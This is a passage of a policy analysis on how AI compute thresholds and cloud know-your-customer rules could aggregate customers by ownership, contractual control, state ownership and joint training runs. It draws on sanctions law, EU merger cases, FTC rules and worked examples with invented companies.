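A shared address is an unreliable substitute for ownership information when deciding which customers to combine. FinCEN treats it as one sign that two businesses are really the same. But BIS points out that firms offering corporate secretarial services can have many companies registered at one address, and it excluded companies from the Affiliates Rule when their owner merely operates from an address on the Entity List. A provider that combined every customer registered in the same office building would treat unrelated companies as affiliates.

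Red Flag 29 partly addresses missing records. An exporter that knows of a listed owner but not the size of the owner's stake must proceed as if it were 50 percent or more, unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. A cloud provider could similarly count all of a customer's compute toward a known owner with an unknown stake until it receives documents, which would give the customer a reason to produce them.

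The approach doesn't work when the owner is unknown, because the provider has no total to add the compute to. The provider could then limit the customer to a few hundred chips, or put it one tier higher than its own use would require. The November 2026 rule similarly pushes data centers to trace their customers' owners, and National Law Review notes that suppliers must keep records of those checks.

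A provider that traces a customer's owners in January may miss a sale in March. National Law Review advises exporters to include ownership statements in their contracts and require notice of any change of control. It also advises them to record the ownership percentages they found and their reasons for each decision. A cloud contract could require the same notice and let the provider restrict the account if the customer fails to give it.

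The regulator also has to say whether an acquired company's past use counts toward the buyer's total. Suppose Walnut used 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the last twelve months and buys all of Linden, which used 7 × 10^25 in the same period. If Linden's past use counts, Walnut's total is 1.2 × 10^26 on the day of the purchase. If the provider counts only Linden's new use, and both companies continue at their current pace, Walnut crosses 10^26 more than eight months after the purchase.

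When a bank finds that two businesses are not independent, FinCEN tells it to combine their transactions "going forward". That makes sense for daily cash totals, which reset each day. But when Walnut buys Linden, it also gets Linden's trained models, so its total should include the compute that went into them. If Walnut later sells Linden but keeps copies of the models, that compute should stay in Walnut's total until it leaves the twelve-month window. If the models also go with Linden, the compute should count toward the new owner's total too.

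## Control without majority ownership

Even a complete list of shareholders may not show who decides how a company uses its chips. Sycamore, an invented Chinese company, owns 20 percent of Rowan, an AI developer in Singapore, and Rowan's founders own the rest. The shareholder agreement lets Sycamore appoint three of Rowan's five directors. The directors hire the managers and approve the budget, so Sycamore can choose what Rowan trains. A majority-ownership test would still treat Rowan as a separate customer.

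A small stake can also carry most of the votes. Founders of technology companies often keep a special class of shares with extra votes. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of the shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote:

founder's share of the votes = 10*s* ÷ (10*s* + 1 − *s*)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder with 15 percent of the shares has 64 percent of the votes, and any holding above 9.1 percent gives a majority. A rule that refers to owning 50 percent therefore has to specify whether it counts shares or votes.

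Vetoes give an investor less power than board seats. An investor that can veto Rowan's budget can stop it from renting a cluster but cannot make it rent one. Start-up investors routinely ask for vetoes, so a regulator that treated every veto as control would count many start-ups' compute as belonging to the funds that invested in them.

Lenders can gain control without owning any shares. Suppose Sycamore lends Rowan $200 million and may convert the loan into 60 percent of Rowan's shares at any time. The share register does not list Sycamore until it converts the loan, but Rowan's managers know that Sycamore can replace them at short notice. The loan may also require Sycamore's consent to large purchases and let it seize shares in Rowan if Rowan misses a payment.

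Supply contracts are harder to judge. If Sycamore buys 90 percent of what Rowan produces and can cancel with 30 days' notice, Rowan will probably do much of what Sycamore asks, but Sycamore has only bargaining power and no right to give Rowan orders. A test that treated dependence as control would find that cloud providers control most AI developers, because a provider can cut off a developer's chips. It would therefore attribute the developers' compute to the providers.

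### How a Chinese VIE works

A variable interest entity (VIE) is a company that another company controls mainly through contracts. Chinese law limits foreign ownership in some industries, including parts of the internet business. Many Chinese internet companies that wanted foreign investors have therefore put the licensed business in a company with Chinese owners and tied that company by contract to a group that foreigners can invest in.

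Mulberry, an invented app developer, is a typical example:

1. The founder sets up Mulberry Holdings in the Cayman Islands and lists it in New York. The founder keeps 10 percent of the shares, and public investors buy the rest.
2. Mulberry Holdings owns all of a Hong Kong company, which owns all of Mulberry Technology in Shenzhen. Chinese law treats Mulberry Technology as foreign-owned, so it cannot hold the license.
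3. The founder and a colleague, both Chinese citizens, own 60 and 40 percent of Mulberry Network. This company holds the license and runs the app.
4. Mulberry Technology signs a set of contracts with Mulberry Network and its two shareholders.

Under a service agreement, Mulberry Network pays Mulberry Technology most of its profit for software, advice and staff. The two shareholders sign powers of attorney that let Mulberry Technology vote their shares. They also give it an option to buy the shares at a low price if Chinese law ever allows the purchase, and pledge the shares as security in case they break the other contracts.

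Suppose users pay Mulberry Network 500 million yuan in a year and its costs before the fee are 400 million. It pays 95 million of the remaining 100 million to Mulberry Technology as the fee. Mulberry Technology can pay its profit as a dividend to the Hong Kong company, which can pass it on to Mulberry Holdings. The board of Mulberry Holdings directs its subsidiaries, and Mulberry Technology uses the powers of attorney to choose the directors of Mulberry Network.

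| Link | Stake | What a majority-ownership test records |
|---|---|---|
| Founder to Mulberry Holdings | 10 percent | No majority owner |
| Mulberry Holdings to the Hong Kong company | 100 percent | Same group |
| Hong Kong company to Mulberry Technology | 100 percent | Same group |
| Mulberry Technology to Mulberry Network | None, only contracts | No connection |
| Founder to Mulberry Network | 60 percent | The founder owns it personally |

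If Mulberry Technology uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and Mulberry Network uses 5 × 10^25, the business as a whole exceeds a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But the ownership test treats them as two unrelated customers, each below the threshold. It also adds Mulberry Network's compute to that of any other company in which the founder personally holds a majority. Pro rata attribution does no better, because it assigns Mulberry Holdings none of Mulberry Network's compute, even though Mulberry Holdings is entitled to 95 percent of Mulberry Network's profit.

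A provider can find this arrangement easily if the group is listed in the United States, because its annual report describes the contracts and their risks. A private group can use the same contracts without publishing anything. Groups can also use such contracts outside China. Mulberry Holdings could sign similar ones with a company in Malaysia whose shares belong to two local residents, and a search of the Malaysian registry would find only the residents.

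Contractual control can also end suddenly. In 2011, Yahoo, then a major shareholder in the Chinese internet company Alibaba, disclosed that Alibaba's payment business, Alipay, now belonged to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Alibaba had also ended the contracts through which it controlled Alipay. Ma said this was necessary to get a payment license from China's central bank. Yahoo said it had learned of the changes only afterward. Alibaba replied that its board had discussed the transfer of ownership as early as 2009. A cloud provider that combines two accounts because of a contract should require the customer to report when that contract ends.

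### How other rules define control

Several existing laws already look beyond ownership, but they were written for different purposes and would group cloud customers differently.

The United Kingdom's 2019 sanctions regulations on Russia apply to companies that a sanctioned person owns or controls. A person controls a company if they hold more than half of its shares or votes, or have the right to appoint most of its board. Under a broader test, a person also controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that they could, if they chose, get it to follow their wishes in most cases or in significant respects, by any means. Board seats, contracts and loans can all be evidence of this. Because the broader test concerns what a person could do, a provider cannot rule out control by showing that the person has never interfered.

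The Council of the European Union's sanctions guidance lists signs of control, such as the power to appoint most of the board, a contract that gives one company a dominant influence over another, the right to use another company's assets, and running two businesses as one. One sign is normally enough to establish control, but a company can still show that it is independent.

Accounting rules had to deal with the VIE earlier, since investors need to know which company's accounts should include its debts. Under US rules, a company must consolidate a VIE, meaning that it includes the VIE in its own accounts, if it has both:

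- the power to direct the activities that matter most to the VIE's economic performance, and
- a duty to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the VIE.

Mulberry Holdings meets both conditions through its subsidiary's contracts. The rule helps with counting compute because no more than one company can consolidate a given VIE, so the same chip-hours cannot count toward two groups. If several companies share the power equally, none of them consolidates it. A provider could ask every large customer whether another company's accounts include it, and for a listed group an auditor will already have checked the answer. But accounts appear once a year, and the "activities that matter most" to a company's profits may not include how it uses its chips.

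US banks also apply a control test to business customers, but it identifies a manager rather than a controlling company. Under a 2016 rule, FinCEN requires banks to identify each individual who owns at least 25 percent of a business customer, plus one individual with significant responsibility for managing it, such as the chief executive. The second requirement applies even when nobody owns 25 percent. For Mulberry Network, the bank would identify a manager but would not learn from this that Mulberry Technology can replace that manager.

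California's SB 53, a law passed in 2025 on developers of the most advanced AI models, comes closest to addressing how to add up a group's total. It defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another, directly or through intermediaries. A developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP has extra duties if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

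Suppose Rowan has trained such a model and has revenues of $40 million, while Sycamore has $600 million. If Sycamore controls Rowan, Rowan counts as a large developer. The law adds all of an affiliate's revenue, rather than a share proportional to the owner's stake, and includes Sycamore's other subsidiaries because they are under "common control" with Rowan. California uses this definition to add up revenue, not compute, so Rowan's training run still has to pass 10^26 FLOP on its own. The law doesn't define control. That may be tolerable when a company asks its own lawyers whether it is covered, but a cloud provider would have to determine who controls companies it knows little about.

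| Rule | Does Sycamore control Rowan? | Does Mulberry Holdings control Mulberry Network? |
|---|---|---|
| UK sanctions regulations | Yes, through the board | Yes, through the contracts |
| EU sanctions guidance | Yes, unless Rowan shows otherwise | Yes, unless it shows otherwise |
| US accounting rules | Depends on whether Rowan meets the definition of a VIE | Yes |
| US bank customer rule | Names one of Rowan's managers | Names one of its managers |
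| California's SB 53 | Probably | Probably |

### Whether the November 2026 rule covers control

The US remote-access rule restricts customers based on where they or their ultimate parents are headquartered, but a note to the rule also mentions control. The headquarters test already applied to chip sales before the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026).

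The test works well for Mulberry. The listed company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but the group runs its business from Shenzhen, so the provider can see that Mulberry is restricted without understanding the contracts. The Malaysian company with two local shareholders is a harder case because its headquarters are in Malaysia and it has no parent if a parent must own shares.

Under Note 3, suppliers must learn from the data center whether any customer is under what Holland & Knight quotes as "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted places. The firm thinks the note "appears to adopt an expansive reading of ultimate parent", so a company could be another's parent by controlling it without owning it.

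Other law firms separate the license requirement from the data center's checks. Wiley's alert on Legal 500 and another law-firm article in National Law Review describe the license requirement in terms of headquarters and ultimate parent, and mention ownership or control only as something the checks should cover. Jones Day goes furthest in the other direction, describing the license requirement itself as covering entities "owned or controlled by individuals or entities in" the restricted countries.

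The three readings give different answers for some customers in Singapore that rent 800 H100s:

| Customer | Ultimate parent by ownership only | Ultimate parent includes control | Any company owned or controlled from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned by a company headquartered in China | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Rowan, with Sycamore's 20 percent and three directors | Not restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
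| Wholly owned by an individual who lives in Shanghai | Not restricted | Unclear | Restricted |
| 5 percent owned by a passive Chinese fund | Not restricted | Not restricted | Probably not restricted |

The individual in Shanghai is a difficult case under the middle reading because the rule refers to an ultimate parent *company*, and a person is not a company. The note, however, covers "persons". It applies according to where a person is, so its wording would include a German living in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen living in Singapore.

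The best support for Holland & Knight's reading is the reason BIS gives for the note. National Law Review quotes the preamble as saying that the checks should keep companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". In a spinoff, the parent gives up its shares, often to its own shareholders, but may keep control through contracts or directors. If the license requirement depended only on majority ownership, a data center could discover that control, report it to its supplier and continue as before, so the check would be of little use in one of the cases BIS had in mind.

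There are also good arguments for the narrow reading. A supplier's knowledge matters only if it concerns something the rule restricts, and the rule restricts access for companies defined by headquarters and ultimate parent. A provider also has to ask about ownership and control to identify the ultimate parent, so the note has a purpose even if it doesn't widen the restriction. BIS can also write an explicit control test when it wants one. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that under a separate rule on exports to China, the laboratory that tests the chips may not be "under the control of" a company headquartered in a restricted country.

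In the suspended Affiliates Rule, BIS treated "other indicia of control" only as a red flag that exporters had to resolve before shipping, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025).

On balance, the narrow reading fits the wording of the license requirement better, while the middle reading fits its purpose better. Jones Day's version is the hardest to reconcile with the text, because BIS repeatedly describes the restricted companies by where they are headquartered. The firm may only have been summarizing loosely, however. BIS could settle the matter by defining "ultimate parent".

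In practice, the narrow reading may not help a supplier much, because incomplete information from the data center counts against the supplier. Suppose the data center reports that Sycamore holds 20 percent of Rowan and appoints some directors, but it has not seen the shareholder agreement. The supplier can't tell whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would consider this enough for control. An earlier BIS list of warning signs includes customers that give incomplete information about the headquarters of their ultimate parent. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) tells companies to scrutinize customers with any ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. A cautious data center will take that to include the 5 percent fund.

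Control matters less when the provider knows whom the work is for. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, and according to the preamble, as Holland & Knight quote it, this includes power provided to customers that train models for such a company. If Rowan trains a model for Sycamore on enough chips to pass the limit, the data center's suppliers need a license regardless of who appoints Rowan's directors. Control still matters for work that Rowan does in its own name and might later share.

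### When the parties disagree about who is in charge

Such a disagreement can last for years, as it did at Arm China, which licenses chip designs to Chinese companies. The British chip designer Arm sold 51 percent of the business to a group of investors in 2018 and kept the rest. In June 2020, Arm and one of the investors announced that the board had voted to replace the chief executive, Allen Wu, but Arm China said publicly that he was still in charge. Wu kept the company's seal, which in China makes documents binding on a company, and stayed in the post until 2022.

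In 2021, Arm China's shareholders and the company itself would have given a provider different answers about who controlled it. The register would have shown the same ownership percentages throughout the dispute. A test based on board appointments would have identified the people who had voted to remove Wu, while a test based on day-to-day management would have identified Wu. The management test is probably more useful for a cloud account, since managers decide what runs on the chips, but it is difficult to apply to a company that is not in a public dispute.

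Disagreement between providers is a serious problem when a customer uses several of them. Suppose three providers independently judge whether Sycamore controls Rowan, and each is right 80 percent of the time. All three agree in only 52 percent of cases (0.8^3 + 0.2^3). If they instead check an ownership percentage, and each gets it right 99 percent of the time, they all agree in 97 percent of cases. These accuracy figures are invented, but any test that requires judgment will produce some inconsistency. A customer could also move its business to the provider that found no control.

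The public body described earlier, which adds up customers' use across providers, could decide each disputed case once and tell every provider the result. This would also suit customers that don't want to show their shareholder agreements to a cloud provider that competes with them.

### A presumption that the customer can rebut

A regulator that tests for control using only percentages gets quick and consistent answers, but companies can see how to avoid being counted together. Sycamore and Mulberry could both avoid it within a few weeks using standard documents. An open-ended control test makes this harder, but a provider with hundreds of large customers cannot read every customer's loan and supply contracts.

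It could combine the two by attributing compute to majority owners automatically and presuming control below that level only when the provider finds one of a short list of facts. For AI developers, a reasonable list might be:

- the right to appoint or remove most of the directors or the chief executive
- powers of attorney, options or convertible loans that cover more than half of the votes
- a contractual right to most of the profits
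- inclusion in another company's consolidated accounts
- exclusive rights to the models that the customer trains

All five can be checked against a document. The list excludes general influence, ordinary vetoes and dependence on a large client or supplier. It includes the fifth item because a company with exclusive rights to a model gets what the compute produced, even if it has no say in how the developer is run. That item is also the most likely to catch ordinary contract work, so the regulator might limit it to customers that train mainly for one client.

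Once the provider finds such a fact, it would count all of the customer's compute toward the presumed controller until the customer showed otherwise. Like the EU's sanctions guidance, this puts the burden of proof on the company that has the documents. Rowan could rebut the presumption by amending the shareholder agreement so that Sycamore appoints only one director. A promise from Rowan that Sycamore's three directors will not take part in decisions about chips would be less convincing, because the directors could still dismiss the managers who make those decisions.

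Because the customer holds the documents, it could leave its VIE contracts out of the file, and the provider might not know to ask for them. The provider could therefore require a signed statement in which the customer either confirms that no item on the list applies or names the company to which one does. An honest customer then has a clear question to answer. If a dishonest customer signs a false statement, the regulator can later punish it without having to prove that it intended to evade the threshold.

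A wrong presumption of control harms a customer much less in a tier system than under an export control. If a provider wrongly combines Rowan with Sycamore and moves it to the top tier, Rowan has to answer more questions for a few weeks, whereas Rowan may lose its chips while BIS considers a license application if a data center wrongly treats it as a restricted company. A regulator can therefore use a broad control test to decide whom to check. It would need a narrower test, or at least a short deadline for ruling on the customer's reply, to decide who may rent chips at all.

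## State-owned companies under one government

A shared majority owner is a good sign that companies can pool their chips if the owner is another company, but a weaker sign if it is a government. The Finnish state owns 70 percent of CSC, which hosts the supercomputer LUMI, and more than half of both the airline Finnair and the energy company Fortum. A cloud provider that applied a 50 percent test literally would treat all three companies as one customer.

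The problem grows with the size of the state sector. China's State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) holds the central government's stakes in nearly a hundred large groups, including China Mobile and State Grid. If a provider combined the usage of a hundred such groups, each using 10^24 FLOP a year (about 80 chips in constant use), the total would reach 10^26 FLOP and put all of them in the top tier. But if a provider never combines state companies, a government can split a large training project among companies it already owns or new ones it creates by decree.

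A regulator could also settle the question unintentionally through its choice of terms. A rule based on the "ultimate parent company" arguably stops below the government, because a ministry is not a company, while a rule based on the "majority owner" can include the government.

### How EU merger law groups state companies

EU merger law is a closer precedent than the 50 percent rules because it adds up a quantity. Under its main test, the European Commission reviews a deal only if the companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. A company's turnover includes that of its group, so the Commission has to decide which other companies belong to a state company's group.

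The European Commission treats two state companies as separate if each has a "power of decision" independent of the other and of the state. It considers whether each company sets its own strategy, business plan and budget, and whether the state can coordinate the companies' commercial conduct. Shared directors are evidence of coordination, while safeguards that keep the companies from exchanging sensitive information are evidence against it.

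In the European Commission's *Case M.7850* (2016), the French energy company EDF and China General Nuclear Power (CGN) planned to take joint control of companies developing nuclear plants at Hinkley Point, Sizewell and Bradwell in Britain. SASAC owned 90 percent of CGN, and Guangdong province owned the rest. CGN's own European turnover was below €250 million, so the Commission could review the deal only if it added the turnover of other state companies.

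EDF and CGN argued that CGN was independent. Under Chinese law, government bodies must not intervene in the legitimate business of state companies. SASAC had chosen seven of CGN's nine directors, but the companies said it could remove them only for misconduct. CGN shared no directors with SASAC, and its confidentiality policy barred it from exchanging confidential information with other state companies.

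The Commission replied that the principle of non-intervention was very broad, and that more specific provisions gave SASAC influence over major decisions. SASAC appointed senior managers, assessed them every year and set their rewards. State companies had to send it annual investment plans and report any project outside the plan. The Commission concluded that SASAC could use these powers to influence CGN's strategy even without a shared director.

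The Commission also had evidence of coordination. In 2014, CGN and another state company, China National Nuclear Corporation, joined an industry alliance. According to the World Nuclear Association, the Chinese government directed its creation, partly to end harmful competition in export markets. In 2015, the two companies agreed to form a joint venture to market a reactor they had developed together. The Commission therefore combined CGN with SASAC's other energy companies, but not with everything SASAC owned.

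The Commission never calculated the energy companies' total turnover. ChemChina, a chemicals group that also refines oil, had more than €250 million of EU turnover, so adding that one company was enough to pass the threshold. The Commission also left open whether companies owned by provinces belonged in the group. It approved the deal without conditions five weeks after EDF and CGN submitted it for review. A compute regulator could likewise stop adding companies once a group passes the threshold, without collecting figures from every state company in a country.

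The Commission had avoided the question in earlier cases because the companies met the turnover thresholds anyway and the deals raised no competition concerns (Gao 2017, *New Developments concerning SOEs in EU Competition Policy*). In one case, involving the Chinese company Sinochem, the Commission said it could not decide on Sinochem's independence without statements and evidence from the Chinese state.

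Emch (2016) warned in *EU merger control complications for Chinese SOE transactions* that Chinese state companies with little or no business in the EU might now have to notify their deals there. Similarly, a state company with a small cloud account could enter the top tier if its compute is counted together with that of other state companies.

### The opposite result in Saudi Arabia

In *Case M.9410* (2020), the European Commission reviewed the oil company Saudi Aramco's purchase of 70 percent of the chemicals company SABIC from the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Aramco was itself 98.5 percent state-owned. If Aramco and SABIC had belonged to the same economic unit, the sale would have been an internal reorganization outside merger law.

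The Commission found Aramco and SABIC were separate. PIF could appoint most of SABIC's board, but no ministers sat on it, and it had shared no directors with Aramco for at least five years. SABIC's rules required directors to act for all shareholders, including the public investors who held 30 percent. Aramco told the Commission that PIF received only limited information from SABIC and had not reviewed its strategy documents. Aramco and PIF had also hired separate advisers and bargained hard over the sale, which would have made little sense within a single group.

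In both cases, the finding gave the Commission the power to review the deal. That does not make either finding wrong, but it shows how much discretion the test allows. The absence of shared directors helped show that SABIC was independent but did little to show that CGN was. The best explanation is that SASAC supervised its companies' investment plans, while PIF apparently behaved like an ordinary investor. But much of the evidence about PIF came from Aramco, which was asking for approval.

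### Where US law stops the chain

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) rules for US merger filings define a "person" as an ultimate parent and everything it controls. The parent must be an "entity", a term that excludes governments and their agencies, other than "a corporation engaged in commerce". The ultimate parent of a state-owned company is therefore normally the highest company in the ownership chain below the government. FTC staff (1989) agreed that a company was its own ultimate parent even though a foreign city owned more than 90 percent of it.

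State holding companies are harder to classify. Staff at the FTC (1987) decided that a state-owned holding corporation had to file because it was engaged in commerce through its subsidiaries, even though it argued that it sold nothing to outsiders. All the companies it controlled therefore belonged to one person. Staff at the FTC (2016) considered an investment company whose parent was a corporation owned equally by two state bodies. They counted only the investment company as an entity and treated its parent as a foreign agency. They gave no reasons, although the inquirer had listed nine factors, such as who appoints the directors and who can dissolve the body.

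Adding up a government's stakes requires deciding which parts of the government belong together. A lawyer asked FTC staff about a company whose majority owners were a holding company run by a national agency, an asset manager under the finance ministry and a city's sovereign wealth fund, all from one country. The lawyer wanted to add up the three stakes to show that the government controlled the company. Staff at the FTC (2023) replied that the information did not support this, because many such funds and holding companies do not count as state actors in merger filings. Such replies are informal staff views that don't bind the FTC.

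US investment screening groups governments differently. *Substantial interest* in the Code of Federal Regulations sets a 49 percent threshold for the stake that "the national or subnational governments of a single foreign state" hold in a foreign investor. That wording appears to combine a province's stake with the central government's.

Sanctions law has no single rule for combining companies owned by the same government, since OFAC decides program by program. For Iran, nearly all of them are combined, because the Code of Federal Regulations defines *Government of Iran* to include any person the state owns or controls, directly or indirectly. For Russia, Directive 4 restricts dealings with the central bank, the finance ministry and the National Wealth Fund. OFAC's *Does the 50 Percent Rule apply to Directive 4* (2022) states that it does not, so these restrictions do not automatically extend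 to companies that the fund half owns.

### Four ways to count five state companies

Arden is an invented country whose government owns five companies that rent chips abroad. The threshold for the top tier is 10^26 FLOP in twelve months, and all of a company's compute use counts toward its majority owner's total.

| Company | Business | Owner | FLOP in twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cypress | AI developer | Sovereign wealth fund, 100 percent | 6 × 10^25 |
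| Hickory | Bank | Sovereign wealth fund, 60 percent | 3 × 10^25 |
| Magnolia | Energy | Sovereign wealth fund, 80 percent | 3 × 10^25 |
| Acacia | Telecoms | Digital ministry, 100 percent | 5 × 10^25 |
| Olive | University computing | Education ministry, 100 percent | 1 × 10^25 |

Arden's government has told Cypress and Acacia to build a national language model. Cypress's engineers work in Acacia's cloud account, and Acacia pays part of Cypress's bill. The other three companies run their own systems.

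| Design | Totals in FLOP | In the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Combine all | All five: 1.8 × 10^26 | All five |
| Combine none | Largest company: 6 × 10^25 | None |
| Combine by ministry or fund | Fund: 1.2 × 10^26; digital ministry: 5 × 10^25; education ministry: 1 × 10^25 | Cypress, Hickory, Magnolia |
| Combine on evidence | Cypress and Acacia: 1.1 × 10^26; the others separately, at most 3 × 10^25 | Cypress, Acacia |

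Combining the compute of all five companies is simple and hard to evade, but it requires staff to examine a university computing company that uses a tenth of the threshold. Counting each company separately misses the national model entirely.

Grouping state-owned companies by ministry or fund can miss companies that work on the same project, and governments can easily rearrange the groups. It is still the most tempting compromise, because a share register usually names the direct owner. In Arden, it leads to checks on a bank and an energy company but not on Acacia, which is half of the project. If the government transfers Cypress from the fund to the digital ministry, the fund's total falls to 6 × 10^25 and the ministry's rises to 1.1 × 10^26. Hickory and Magnolia then leave the top tier and Acacia enters it, although nobody's use of compute has changed.

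The evidence-based design gives the most sensible result here, but only because someone noticed the arrangement. A provider may see that Cypress and Acacia share engineers and bills, but it is unlikely to see an instruction from a minister, especially if the two companies rent from different providers. A public body that adds up use across providers would be better placed to investigate.

A regulator should be careful about adopting the whole EU test. Its second part depends on whether the state can coordinate companies, and a government can coordinate almost any companies it owns if it tries. A compute rule would do better to require some sign that the government is directing the companies' AI work, or that the companies share chips, staff or models. The regulator could look for those signs first among state companies that train AI models, just as the Commission looked only at energy.

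The earlier suggestion for private groups was to combine companies under one majority owner unless they prove their independence. A different default is defensible for governments, because a private owner of several large compute users has usually assembled them for related business reasons, while a state may own an airline, a bank and a university for unrelated reasons. The private rule should still apply within each state company's own group, so China Mobile's subsidiaries should be counted with China Mobile, whoever owns the parent.

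### Funds, central enterprises and public supercomputers

Sovereign wealth funds can be either investors or managers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that the sovereign fund Mubadala helped to found, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI, and a majority test rightly counts those two rivals separately. PIF is a harder case because it owns the AI company Humain and most of the telecoms company stc.

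PIF's hands-off relationship with SABIC does not settle how to treat Humain. PIF launched Humain in May 2025 with its own chairman, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, as Humain's chairman too. Since the absence of ministers helped SABIC, his role should count as evidence that the state directs Humain. It does not show that stc takes part in Humain's projects. A regulator should therefore look for a link to each company before adding its compute, instead of deciding once for the whole fund.

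The same applies to Chinese central enterprises. The Commission's evidence about CGN concerned nuclear power, so it does not show that China Mobile and State Grid train models together. Grouping by supervisor would also split China's state sector arbitrarily, because the finance ministry and the state investment company Central Huijin hold the largest stakes in the big banks, while SASAC supervises the telecoms companies.

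Ownership tests are hard to apply to public supercomputing in Europe. Many public universities have no shares for a percentage test to measure, while a test based on public funding could combine every state university in a country. No single government owns a majority of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. If one of these bodies rented extra chips and allocated them to researchers, the regulator could treat it like the reseller Oak and count each chip-hour toward the research group that used it.

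### What a headquarters test avoids and what it misses

The US remote-access rule avoids most of this because it depends on where a company is headquartered. A Chinese state bank and a private Chinese game company are both restricted, so no one has to decide whether SASAC directs either. The rule also requires a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States that meet reporting requirements. State-owned and private companies in Malaysia face the same requirement.

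This simple test has two weaknesses. The Gulf monarchies are not on the list of arms-embargoed countries, so the remote-access limit does not cover a Gulf fund that spreads a large project over ten companies at home or abroad. Within the listed countries, a provider cannot use the test to distinguish a small private company from one whose government has assigned it a national AI project.

Whether state-owned companies count as one customer also matters if BIS applies its 12 million TPP limit to each customer separately. Suppose China Mobile and China Telecom each rent 500 H100s at the same site in Norway. Counted together, they have about 16 million TPP and exceed the limit, but counted separately, each has about 8 million and stays under it.

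### Diplomacy, reciprocity and proof

Governments may object that combining their companies is an accusation. China's law formally separates the state's role as owner from the running of its companies, so a finding that they act as one contradicts an official position. A regulator can reduce the offense by using the same criteria for every country and giving its reasons privately to the companies concerned. The Commission's test had already appeared in a 2009 decision on a purchase by EDF, which then belonged mostly to the French state, so it did not originate with China. The consequences are also mild, since CGN's deal went through and a higher tier only means closer checks.

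Reciprocity is a more practical concern for the United States. If a US rule combined all of a foreign government's companies, other countries could treat the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, as one customer with the Energy Department's laboratories. At a low ownership threshold, they might also add Intel, in which the US government took a stake of about 10% in August 2025. This is a good reason not to combine state-owned companies automatically. It is a weaker reason not to combine them when there is evidence that they share a training project, since the United States could accept the same treatment for federal bodies that do so.

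The hardest objection is that no state company can prove its independence. A government can change its instructions at any time, and the Commission could not settle Sinochem's position without evidence from the state whose influence was in question. If companies bore the burden of proof, many honest state companies would fail. SABIC succeeded partly because it was listed and had outside shareholders, advantages a wholly state-owned company lacks.

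Hickory, the bank in Arden, could show that it has its own cloud accounts and engineers, that no ministry approves its compute purchases, and that it has neither sent models to Cypress nor received any from it. This is easier than showing that its government could never interfere, which Hickory does not need to do. The provider could confirm some of this from account records, and Hickory could sign a declaration covering the rest. These checks would miss a government that hides its instructions and moves model files on a hard drive. To limit that risk, the public body could add up the compute used by all state companies in a country that train models, and ask for such declarations whenever the total passes the threshold. The companies would stay in separate tiers until the public body found a link.

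## Jointly developed and multi-party training runs

Cypress and Acacia, the two state companies in Arden, trained a model together because one government owned both. Companies with no common owner also share training runs. Tests of ownership and control don't help in those cases, because only a contract about one model links the partners. A counting rule therefore has to specify which of them the compute counts toward.

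### How companies share a run

The partners in a joint venture set up a company that rents the chips, so the shareholdings in that company decide whose compute total rises, as they did for Yew. No joint venture seems to have published the compute of a large run. The closest documented case is Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia trained together in 2021 without forming a company. It had 530 billion parameters and was trained on about 270 billion tokens, which comes to 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

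A developer can also train on a partner's cluster. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on chips that Microsoft provided, and reported using 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and in September 2020 obtained an exclusive license to the model. Under a KYC rule, Microsoft would have had to check a customer whose project it stood to gain from. Anthropic trains on the chips of Amazon and Google, which are also its investors. Training on a partner's cluster is probably the only form of sharing that is common at 10^26 FLOP today.

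Research consortia usually work on public supercomputers. In 2022, BigScience, a group of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, trained the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The run took about 1.08 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

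Contractors seldom publish figures for work they do for clients. One exception is BTLM-3B, a small model that the chip company Cerebras trained for the Opentensor Foundation in 2023. The run used roughly 10^22 FLOP on a supercomputer that Cerebras had built with the Abu Dhabi company G42. It involved three organizations, though almost no regulator would be concerned with a run that small.

Finally, people can pool machines over the internet. Thirty independent contributors supplied the chips for INTELLECT-1, which the US start-up Prime Intellect finished training in late 2024. The run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

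### Four attribution rules for one project

Laurel, Hawthorn and Teak, three invented and unrelated companies, train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Laurel rents the cluster, and its engineers run the job. Laurel pays 20 percent of the cost, Hawthorn 50 percent and Teak 30 percent. Hawthorn and Teak each receive the finished parameters. Laurel keeps no copy but earns a share of the revenue. None of them uses any other compute, and the top tier starts at 10^26 FLOP.

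| Rule | Laurel | Hawthorn | Teak | Sum of the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute to every partner | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| To each partner by share of cost | 2.4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| All to the lead operator | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
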